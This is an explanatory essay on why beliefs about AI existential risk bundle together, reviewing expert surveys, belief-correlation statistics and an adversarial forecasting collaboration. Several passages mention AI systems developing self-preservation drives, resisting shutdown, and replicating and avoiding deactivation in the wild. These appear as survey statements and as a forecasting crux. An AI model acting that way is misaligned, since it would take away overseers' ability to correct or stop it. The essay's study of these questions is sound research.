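# Why opinions on AI risk cluster: correlated cruxes and belief networks

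## What does it mean for opinions on AI risk to come in bundles?

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how likely it is to cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Many of them give their own probability, known as P(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates from 0% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks) to almost 100% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject). Part of the spread comes from different definitions of "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that some people count only extinction, while others include the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard method for estimating the probability.

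Still, definitions can't explain why estimates range from 0% to almost 100%. The estimates also depend on more specific beliefs. Someone who expects AI to improve explosively often also thinks that it will be hard to control and that governments will bungle the response, while someone who doubts one of these things often doubts all of them. A bundle is a set of beliefs like this, where knowing one of a person's beliefs helps to predict the rest.

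### The four beliefs

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff raises P(doom) because it leaves little time to notice a problem and fix it. (It differs from a timeline, which is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. One can expect human-level AI in thirty years and a takeoff of a few weeks after that.)

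*Alignment difficulty* is how hard it is to make a very capable AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. The harder this is, the more likely someone is to build a powerful system that pursues something else.

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which an AI system pursues its own aims across situations instead of behaving as a tool. It matters because a system with its own aims has a reason to get around people who try to correct it, whereas a faulty tool mostly just fails.

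*Institutional competence* is how well companies, governments and other bodies can be expected to notice AI dangers and respond to them. High competence lowers P(doom) even if the technical problem is hard.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, gives a simple way to combine these. He separates the "problem profile", meaning the technical facts that determine how hard alignment is, from the "competence profile", meaning the range of such problems that civilization would handle without disaster. The chance of failure is then a sum over the possible problems:

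P(failure) = Σ P(problem) × P(failure given that problem)

Bundling helps push estimates of AI risk toward the extremes, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one person gives an 80% chance that alignment is hard, and thinks institutions would fail 90% of the time if it is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. Her overall probability of failure is 74%. A second person gives a 20% chance that alignment is hard, and expects institutions to fail 20% of the time if it is hard and 1% if it is easy. His overall probability is about 5%. If they swapped views of institutions, her estimate would fall to about 16% and his would rise to 26%. So if pessimism about the technology were unrelated to pessimism about institutions, many more people would land somewhere in the middle.

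Each of the four beliefs is a candidate crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. There are many other candidates. *The Crux List*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, is a very long list of questions that could change someone's estimate of the risk. He concluded that there are many smaller disagreements that interact, rather than one compact central one.

These disagreements seem to be more about predictions and causes than about values. The best evidence comes from Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025). *Why They Disagree* used language models to extract the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI, then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and identified where each pair first diverged. About two-thirds of these root disagreements concerned forecasts or claims about cause and effect, and only 11% concerned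 values. I wouldn't rely on the exact percentage, because speakers often leave their values unstated and the models had to infer many of them. But in one pair, LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and disagree about what the technology will do.

### Two portraits

The two people below are composites, made up to illustrate the pattern.

The concerned person expects AI to take over AI research and far surpass human ability within months. She thinks, as *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues, that a machine able to do science would vastly outperform people almost at once. She doubts that safety methods tested on weak systems will work on strong ones, and she thinks nobody will get a second try if they don't. She expects the strong systems to have aims of their own and resist shutdown, companies to race each other, and governments to understand too late. Her P(doom)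 is 80%.

The sceptical one expects AI to improve steadily and its effects to arrive over decades, as firms and public bodies learn to use it. He has read *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) and agrees that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Because engineers design AI systems, he sees no reason for the systems to develop a drive to survive. Institutions coped with electricity, though clumsily, and he thinks they will cope with AI too. His P(doom) is below 1%.

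Real people's opinions fit these bundles less neatly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the parts of a worldview form a "tight bundle" and that anyone who mixes theirs with the opposing one risks an inconsistent hodgepodge. But they grant in the same piece that a reader can coherently accept their economic argument and not their safety argument, because the two barely overlap. They also complain about "sclerotic" institutions, which in their account are a reason for AI to spread slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* separates other parts of the bundle, arguing that the transformation could be slow and still be unlike that of any earlier technology. *Understanding AI as a social technology* likewise divides the public debate into two questions, how soon AI will have widespread consequences and whether it will have an agenda of its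 own.

Even the opposing sides share some of the four beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. They all agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path. They disagreed about whether means of control other than alignment would still work on systems much more capable than people.

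### Correlation, latent variables and camps

Writers on this subject often treat three different claims as one. The first is that the beliefs correlate across people, so those who score above average on one tend to score above average on another. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.) A stronger claim is that one or a few latent variables account for the correlations. A latent variable is an unmeasured trait or belief that researchers infer from answers to several questions, as they infer mathematical ability from test items. The strongest claim is that people fall into camps, which are groups that each share a bundle of beliefs, with few people in between.

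The table shows three invented populations of six people. Each person rates four statements from 0 to 10, in this order: takeoff will be fast, AI will have its own goals, alignment is hard, institutions will respond badly.

| Person | "Pairs" | "Spread" | "Split" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
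| 4 | 5, 5, 8, 8 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| 5 | 8, 8, 5, 5 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| 6 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 9, 9, 9, 9 |

In Pairs, every belief correlates positively with every other. Takeoff and goals correlate perfectly, as do alignment and institutions, and the correlation between the two pairs is 0.5. A single latent variable can't account for this, because answers would then be uncorrelated among people with the same amount of it. Persons 1 and 2 agree exactly on takeoff and goals, yet the one with the higher answer on alignment also has the higher answer on institutions. Two latent variables would fit, perhaps one about the machines and one about how well people cope with them. But the pattern could also arise without any latent variable, if people simply infer goals from takeoff speed and bad institutions from hard alignment, so a good statistical fit doesn't settle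 whether a latent trait exists.

In Spread, a single latent variable, with one value per person, reproduces every answer. But Spread has no camps, because people are evenly spaced along that variable, while Split has a gap. The correlation between any two beliefs is exactly 1 in both Spread and Split, so even a perfect correlation can't establish that camps exist, and one has to count the people in the middle instead.

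This mistake is easy to make. *The Economics of p(doom)* credits Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, with identifying two polarized camps of experts. But Field's map of the two worldviews shows correlations between statements, and a population like Spread could produce those correlations.

Researchers can also look for groups directly. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe et al. (2026) applied latent class analysis, which sorts people by their patterns of answers, to 5,255 survey respondents. They settled on four groups: the most trusting, the most alarmed, and two in between, one noncommittal and one worried but well short of alarmed. These respondents were not AI experts, so the result doesn't carry over to the people in this dispute. The classes are also not necessarily separate camps, because the same kind of method could divide Spread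 into low, middle and high groups with no gap between them.

### Across people and within one person

A correlation between two beliefs across people also doesn't show whether anyone treats one as evidence for the other. Suppose Mara gives fast takeoff and hard alignment an 80% chance each, and would keep her alignment estimate at 80% even if she learned that takeoff would be slow. Tom gives each 20%, and learning the speed of takeoff wouldn't change his alignment estimate either. In a population of people like Mara and Tom, the two beliefs correlate perfectly. But if Mara treated fast takeoff as evidence for hard alignment, her P(hard alignment given fast takeoff) would be higher than her P(hard alignment), and for her the two are equal.

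Two beliefs can also be linked in each person's reasoning without being correlated across people. If everyone gives fast takeoff a 50% chance, that estimate can't correlate with any other opinion, even if each person would sharply revise their view of alignment on learning whether takeoff will be fast.

Sometimes the relationship across people even has the opposite sign from the relationship within one person. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives a classic example: people who respond faster on a task are often also more accurate, but a person who tries to go faster becomes less accurate.

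Political psychologists have run into the same problem with opinions. Americans who are pro-choice on abortion also tend to oppose the death penalty, but people may hold both attitudes without seeing them as connected, as the psychologist Mark Brandt explained in *How we connect our political beliefs* (Grossmann 2022). *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems* (Brandt and Morgan 2021) used surveys that questioned the same Dutch and American respondents repeatedly, over periods from six months to ten years. Correlations between people were larger than correlations within a person over time, and some differed in direction. Forecasts about AI may behave differently from political attitudes, but a survey that questions each AI researcher once can only find correlations between people. To learn how Mara reasons, one has to ask her what she would believe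 if takeoff turned out slow, or question her again after she has changed her mind.

### Four explanations for the bundle

Perhaps the beliefs are logically linked, so that some are good evidence for others. Koçak and colleagues found something like this when they compared LeCun's and Yampolskiy's views. One root disagreement was whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and by their analysis, settling it would resolve four others. If logic produces the bundle, two beliefs should correlate positively where one is good evidence for the other, negatively where one is evidence against the other, and not at all where no good argument connects them. People should also be able to explain the connection, and someone who changes her mind about one belief should revise only those that depended on it.

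One possible explanation is a shared underlying attitude. In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) suspected that many people first decide how doomed things feel, then base their answers to specific questions on that feeling. He was prompted by a survey in which climate experts who expected severe damage, and had little faith in current efforts to limit it, were more opposed to geoengineering. He had expected them to be more supportive of a backup plan. If this explanation is right, correlations should appear nearly everywhere, even between questions with no argument to connect them, and one latent variable should account for most of the correlations.

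Heninger listed nine questions about AI, from timelines to the enforcement of governance, and proposed an exercise in which you pick a gloomy or hopeful answer to each at random, then try to write a plausible future that fits them all. If most of the 512 combinations make sensible stories, logic alone can't explain why people would stick to the all-gloomy and all-hopeful ones. Heninger said he had only a vague impression that the answers correlate. He also allowed that some pairs should, though people would disagree about which. For example, he reads the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as thinking that short timelines make a fast takeoff less likely.

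*Consistency pressure* is the tendency to change a belief that conflicts with the beliefs linked to it. The person must feel these links, but they needn't be logically sound. If this explanation is right, mixed positions should be unstable, bundles should tighten as people think longer about the subject, and a change in one belief should spread to linked beliefs over the following months. Under some conditions, people could abandon intermediate positions, and a continuum of opinion would split into camps.

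*Social influence.* People may learn from others which beliefs go together. Brandt thinks political belief systems form partly this way, as people notice which attitudes their friends, colleagues and favourite politicians tend to hold together. If opinions on AI risk form this way too, communities that have seen the same evidence should hold different bundles, newcomers should adopt several of the beliefs at about the time they join, and people who work out their views alone should hold more unusual combinations.

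Several of these explanations could hold at once, and some findings fit more than one. Brandt reports that politically engaged Americans are more likely to see the standard liberal or conservative positions as belonging together. Either social influence or consistency pressure could explain this, because engaged people have both had more exposure to their own side and spent more time thinking about politics. A better test would follow people who become convinced that alignment is easier than they thought, while their friends and news sources stay the same, and check whether their opinion of governments also improves.

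## How strongly do the beliefs go together in surveys?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Heninger's essay about a general factor of doom, agreed that several pessimistic beliefs should in theory correlate only mildly with views on timelines and takeoff, and suggested measuring how much they correlate in practice. Hardly anyone has done this, and the closest attempt is Field's survey, which is the source of the claim that AI experts hold two opposed worldviews.

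### Nine statements and 111 experts

Field emailed 1,090 people who worked in machine learning or had published in it, and 111 responded. Most of the people emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which Field also held.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field used a language model to extract objections to worrying about AI from 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the main objections into statements. Several statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

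The table shows each group's average rating. The last column gives the gap between safety researchers and academics in standard deviations, a measure of how much all respondents' answers to that statement varied.

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.4 |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.2 |
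| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.0 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.0 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 0.9 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 0.7 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 0.5 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 0.3 |
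| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 0.1 |

Safety researchers differ most from the other groups on whether people exaggerate the danger and whether an off switch would work. They are much closer to academics on whether AI will have goals and drives of its own, which is a little surprising if the main disagreement between the two sides is about goal-directedness. People in industry are slightly firmer than safety researchers in rejecting the idea that safety work wastes time.

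The smaller gaps may be due to chance, though. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. With so few people, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, but not one of 1.4.

### Are there two clusters?

Field describes two worldviews. In "AI as a controllable tool", AI won't have its own goals, we can turn it off, and the risks are overstated. In "AI as an uncontrollable agent", AI develops self-preservation drives, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The main evidence is a network diagram, in which Field drew a line between two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant.

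A correlation of 0.25 is real but modest. If two beliefs correlate at 0.25 and respondents are split into upper and lower halves on each, someone in the upper half on one has about a 58% chance of being in the upper half on the other, compared with 50% if the beliefs are unrelated. With 111 respondents, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true one from about 0.07 to 0.42. Some of the links in Field's diagram are stronger than this minimum, but Field included only the five of the nine statements with the strongest correlations, so the diagram can't show how strongly opinions about AI correlate in general.

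The two groups of statements are also nearly opposites. If you think advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, you can hardly also think they will be tools without drives. Similarly, "the risks are overstated" tends to conflict with "researchers should be concerned". Reversing the scoring of the "agent" statements could merge the two clusters into one scale, running from unworried to worried. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. This habit strengthens correlations between statements worded in the same direction and weakens the negative correlations between statements worded in opposite directions, so it can make a single scale look like two clusters.

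Clusters of statements aren't camps of people, either. Field reports no factor analysis, which would estimate how many latent variables the answers require, and no analysis that sorts the respondents into groups. But some of the published figures give a rough idea of how many people were in the middle:

- 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, although Field puts the two statements in opposite worldviews. (There is nothing inconsistent about this. One can think a risk is exaggerated and still worth some attention.)
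- The averages, standard deviations and shares of agreement also limit how many people can have chosen the neutral answer. On each of the two statements about AI having goals or drives, it was at least about a fifth. On the off switch the numbers allow almost anything from no neutral answers to about a third, so opinion there might really be split.

A handful of safety researchers may also account for much of the correlations. Suppose they answered as in the table, and everyone else's opinions were uncorrelated with one another. The correlation between "the risks are overstated" and "we can always turn it off" would then be roughly the product of the two groups' shares and the gaps between the groups on the two statements, 0.09 × 0.91 × 1.4 × 1.2, or about 0.14. That is over half of the 0.25 needed for a line in the diagram. Field doesn't report the correlations without safety researchers,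 which would be the simplest way to check whether these opinions also go together among ordinary machine learning researchers.

For the diagram item that Field labels "timelines", respondents said when we *should* build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". The item measures a preference, and someone who expects AGI in three years may wish that nobody would ever build it. People who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, and people who never wanted it gave 1.8. This is what you'd expect if people base their preference on how dangerous they think AGI is. It doesn't show that people who expect AGI soon also tend to expect it to be hard to control.

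The survey covers goal-directedness well. It covers alignment difficulty only indirectly, through a question about the off switch, because a system could be badly aligned and still easy to turn off. It has no questions about the other two beliefs in the bundle, takeoff speed and institutional competence.

### The question about AI welfare

Field found that the statement about AI welfare barely correlates with the others, so the correlations among the other statements probably have something to do with danger and control specifically. If respondents were just expressing a general feeling that advanced AI is a big deal, or agreeing with everything, their answers on welfare should have followed their answers on danger.

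The welfare result is weaker evidence against the idea that a general feeling of doom links these beliefs, because neither answer on welfare is clearly the gloomy one. It is also slight evidence against the idea that the beliefs go together because they are logically connected. Many philosophers think that having desires is one reason for a being to matter morally, so people who expect AIs to have their own goals have some reason to take AI welfare more seriously.

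In the table, safety researchers rated the welfare statement a full point higher than academics did, which doesn't fit Field's further claim that support for it is similar across professional groups. The sample includes so few safety researchers that a gap this large can exist even when the overall correlation is close to zero. Concern about AI welfare might therefore be a belief that safety researchers share as a community without being part of a bundle of beliefs that other experts share.

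### Do familiarity and persuasion change opinions?

People who knew more AI safety vocabulary worried more. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like staying switched on, correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks are overstated. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But worried people have more reason to read about safety, and learning the vocabulary often means spending time among people who already hold the whole set of beliefs.

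An experiment could separate these, and Field tried a small one. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describing rapid AI progress, or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that people have robust worldviews that resist new arguments. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading may also have been too little to change views formed over years of working in a field.

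A longer event did change people's estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a talk at Harvard. Soares, who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, made his case and answered objections for about an hour. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had read or heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

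There was no control group, and the speaker helped run the survey, so some people may have felt they should report being persuaded. Prior familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the talk, unlike in Field's sample, so the relationship between knowledge and concern seems to depend a lot on who is surveyed. This audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, which probably left out most people who knew the arguments and found them silly.

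The Harvard results can't show whether the other beliefs in the bundle changed. Kestin and Soares didn't ask about takeoff or goals, and they told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. That assumption removes much of the disagreement about institutions from the estimate.

### Timelines and short-term forecasts

Another way to look for bundles of beliefs is to ask people for predictions that can soon be checked. In the website AI Digest's 2025 survey, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year, and the research group Epoch AI analysed the results. Most of the forecasters came from AI Digest's audience. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome,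 such as human extinction.

People who expected these machines before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI points out that these beliefs don't have to go together. A person can expect scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines if they think the tests are a poor guide to real work. Ege Erdil, who has publicly argued for a timeline of several decades, differs from the *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland largely on how well the tests reflect real work.

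Yet the two groups were about equally accurate on the benchmark questions. People with earlier timelines scored −0.014 on average and those with later timelines scored +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ranged from around −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). So a year of benchmark results gave neither group much reason to adopt the other's timeline, even though their forecasts had differed as expected from their timelines.

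The forecasters' errors also were not all in the same direction. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. If public attention helps a society respond to AI, this rather worried group was too optimistic about one part of institutional competence.

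Epoch AI doesn't report whether the people with earlier timelines also gave higher chances of disaster. Even if it did, this sample would be poor for judging how strongly the beliefs go together, because 90% of the forecasters expected machines that outperform workers at everything by 2040. Correlations usually shrink when a sample leaves out most of the people at one end of the range. For example, someone who studied only professional basketball players might conclude that height hardly matters in basketball.

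### Two risk questions from 2021

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, 2021). One question asked how likely it was that too little technical safety research by humanity would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been, and the median answer was 20%. The other asked the same about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%.

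Bensinger published the answers without analysing them. The two probabilities have a correlation of about 0.7 in the 19 pairs of answers he quotes with respondents' comments. People who gave high probabilities were more likely to comment, so the correlation across all 44 respondents could be different. A strong correlation is unsurprising, since the two questions cover many of the same disasters.

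Some people gave very different answers to the two questions. One answered 26% to the first and 66% to the second, explaining that even if researchers solved alignment, the company building the AI might apply the solution badly or not at all. Another answered 20% and 90%, saying that avoiding disaster would take major efforts on much more than technical research. Of the 13 people who answered at least 50% to the second question, five answered 26% or less to the first. Some of these gaps come from the wording (one person who answered 50% to the second question said a narrower reading would lower their answer to about 15%). But the gaps also show that people can agree that AI is very dangerous and disagree about how much of the danger better technical research could remove.

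Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would put more than a 10% probability on a claim close to his first question. Among respondents who named one of those organizations and did technical or strategy research, 58% gave a probability that high, which shows that even someone inside a small community can overestimate how uniform its opinions are.

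### Larger surveys and factor analyses

Surveys of thousands of AI researchers have mostly covered other topics. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from mid-2024. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. When asked for the one thing that worried them most about AI, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

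The correlation is only about 0.1, despite the fivefold difference, because nearly everyone in both groups named something else. Because the survey asked for a single worry, it also missed anyone who would have put extinction second. Beliefs about AI may not all line up between optimism and pessimism, since the people in this survey who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

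Luye Bao and two co-authors sorted 2,352 AI scientists into groups by their answers, which Field did not do. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise this 2025 analysis. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 29% had ambiguous views, 21% were positive, and about 10% were sceptical. The size of the first group is evidence against a general mood about AI driving all of these opinions, because people who saw high risks should then mostly have seen low benefits.

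An earlier version of this research appears in Bao's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*. Bao found that scientists and the American public perceived similar levels of risk, but scientists saw much more benefit. These opinions concern AI's effects on society in general, so they don't show whether scientists who expect a fast takeoff also expect alignment to be hard. The finding does suggest that surveys should measure hopes and fears separately.

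*What governs attitudes towards AI* is the closest thing to a factor analysis of the underlying attitudes. It used structural equation modelling, which estimates how latent variables influence people's answers and each other, and covered 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers studying for a master's degree in computer science. General aversion to risk, scepticism about technology, and cultural values such as individualism and egalitarianism all helped to explain attitudes to AI, which is some support for a shared underlying attitude. However, expected benefits influenced whether people wanted AI to be used but not how they wanted it governed, so a single scale from pro-AI to anti-AI wouldn't fully describe their attitudes. The questions concerned six practical uses of AI, and people may reason differently about extinction.

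Surveys of safety researchers tend to have the opposite problem: their questions are more relevant, but they have too few respondents. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, for example, reports polls in which 14 researchers rated 14 statements. In a group that size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a much bigger survey of AI researchers, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Heninger has checked some of the survey's data for a general factor of doom.

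No published survey seems to have measured all four beliefs in the same people and reported how they correlate. Takeoff speed gets especially little attention, even though it is often the first thing the two sides argue over. The AI Impacts survey has asked how likely AI is to become vastly better than humans within two years of first outperforming them at every task, but neither Field nor Bensinger asked about this. A survey of all four beliefs would need only about 340 respondents to estimate a correlation of 0.25 to within 0.1 either way, provided they included plenty of sceptics. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions experts repeatedly, is a natural place to add the missing questions. An adversarial collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters asked more directly what would change each side's P(doom).

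## What did opposed forecasters find when they looked for their cruxes?

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, recruited 22 people to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed about AI. Eleven were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven thought this very unlikely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

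The project grew out of the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of very accurate predictions) estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) recounts that long debate hardly brought the two groups closer. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. The new project gave fewer people much more time to discuss AI risk alone.

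### Eight weeks of argument

The sceptics came from the earlier tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted people likely to put that chance above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, then searched more widely among safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well.

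P(doom) in this study means the probability that by 2100 AI causes human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world population stays below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrow enough to exclude a future in which AI permanently rules over billions of people. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the focus on extinction confusing because they thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

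The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Members of opposite groups met in pairs on video calls, summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

| P(doom) | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
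|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Little of even the small change in the medians came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the political and public response to AI that spring. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination and a slowdown had come to look more likely. These three changed their minds about institutions and revised P(doom) accordingly. Rosenberg and colleagues don't report whether they also became more hopeful about alignment, so we can't tell whether the other beliefs in the bundle changed too.

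The results counted against Alexander's explanation. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and the sceptics' lists of arguments for concern closely resembled the concerned participants' own, and vice versa. People can summarise an argument without feeling its force, and a few participants complained that the other group still misunderstood them. But after 80 hours, it's hard to attribute a more than hundredfold difference to unfamiliarity with the arguments.

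### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. Participants gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four questions that were more elaborate. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and what their P(doom) would be if it happened. Their P(doom) if it didn't happen can then be calculated.

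*Value of information* measures how much one person should expect to learn from the answer. If a person's P(doom) would go from p to q, the size of the change is

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each is. An alarming event therefore scores low if it is very unlikely. To make the scores easier to read, Rosenberg and colleagues divide them by the score of a perfect oracle, which would tell the person whether AI will cause the catastrophe.

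Suppose someone has a P(doom) of 20% and gives an event a 35% chance. She would raise her P(doom) to 28% if the event happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. A question about that event is worth only about 2% of the oracle, so a question can score a few percent even when its answer would noticeably change someone's mind. The single best question was worth 5% for the median concerned participant and 10% for the median sceptic.

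*Value of discrimination* measures how much less two people should expect to disagree once they know the answer to a question. Suppose one person's P(doom) is 1% and another's is 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Whether that growth will happen is a nearly perfect crux, because it is the only thing they disagree about, and finding out would remove almost all of their disagreement.

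None of the real cruxes came close. The best shared one was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities (then called ARC Evals), or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, 49 had some version of this question as their best crux. The report works through the numbers for a typical pair, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

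| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(doom) at present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the METR finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| P(doom) if METR finds this | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| P(doom) if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The method combines their two estimates of the event's probability into one, about 22%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is 1 point less than now. (The published figures are 5.35% and 1.2 points. They come from measuring disagreement on a logarithmic scale, as with D above, then applying the resulting percentage to the 22.7 points.)

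A positive finding would push Blake and Yael further apart. They expect to converge only because the finding probably won't come, and Yael will worry less if it doesn't. If both gave the finding the same probability, they would expect the gap to stay at 22.7 points, because nobody can coherently expect their own estimate to go down on average.

Blake and Yael mostly disagree about what would follow if AI could copy itself and resist shutdown, and so do the sceptical and concerned groups. If AI were found to have these abilities, the median sceptic's P(doom) would be 1% and the median concerned participant's 25%. If the dispute were mainly about whether AI will soon have these abilities, assuming that it does should have removed most of the gap.

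This result is less striking than it looks, because events before 2030 can provide only limited evidence about the rest of the century, and a person with a P(doom) of 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance of that estimate ever reaching 1%. Pairs also differed a lot. The same question would remove 23% of the disagreement between a sceptic called Flint, who gave the METR finding a 1% chance, and a concerned participant called Riley, who gave it 55%.

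### Why the two groups wanted different evidence

The table gives median answers for some of the highest-scoring questions. Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: P(doom) if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: P(doom) if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their P(doom) | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
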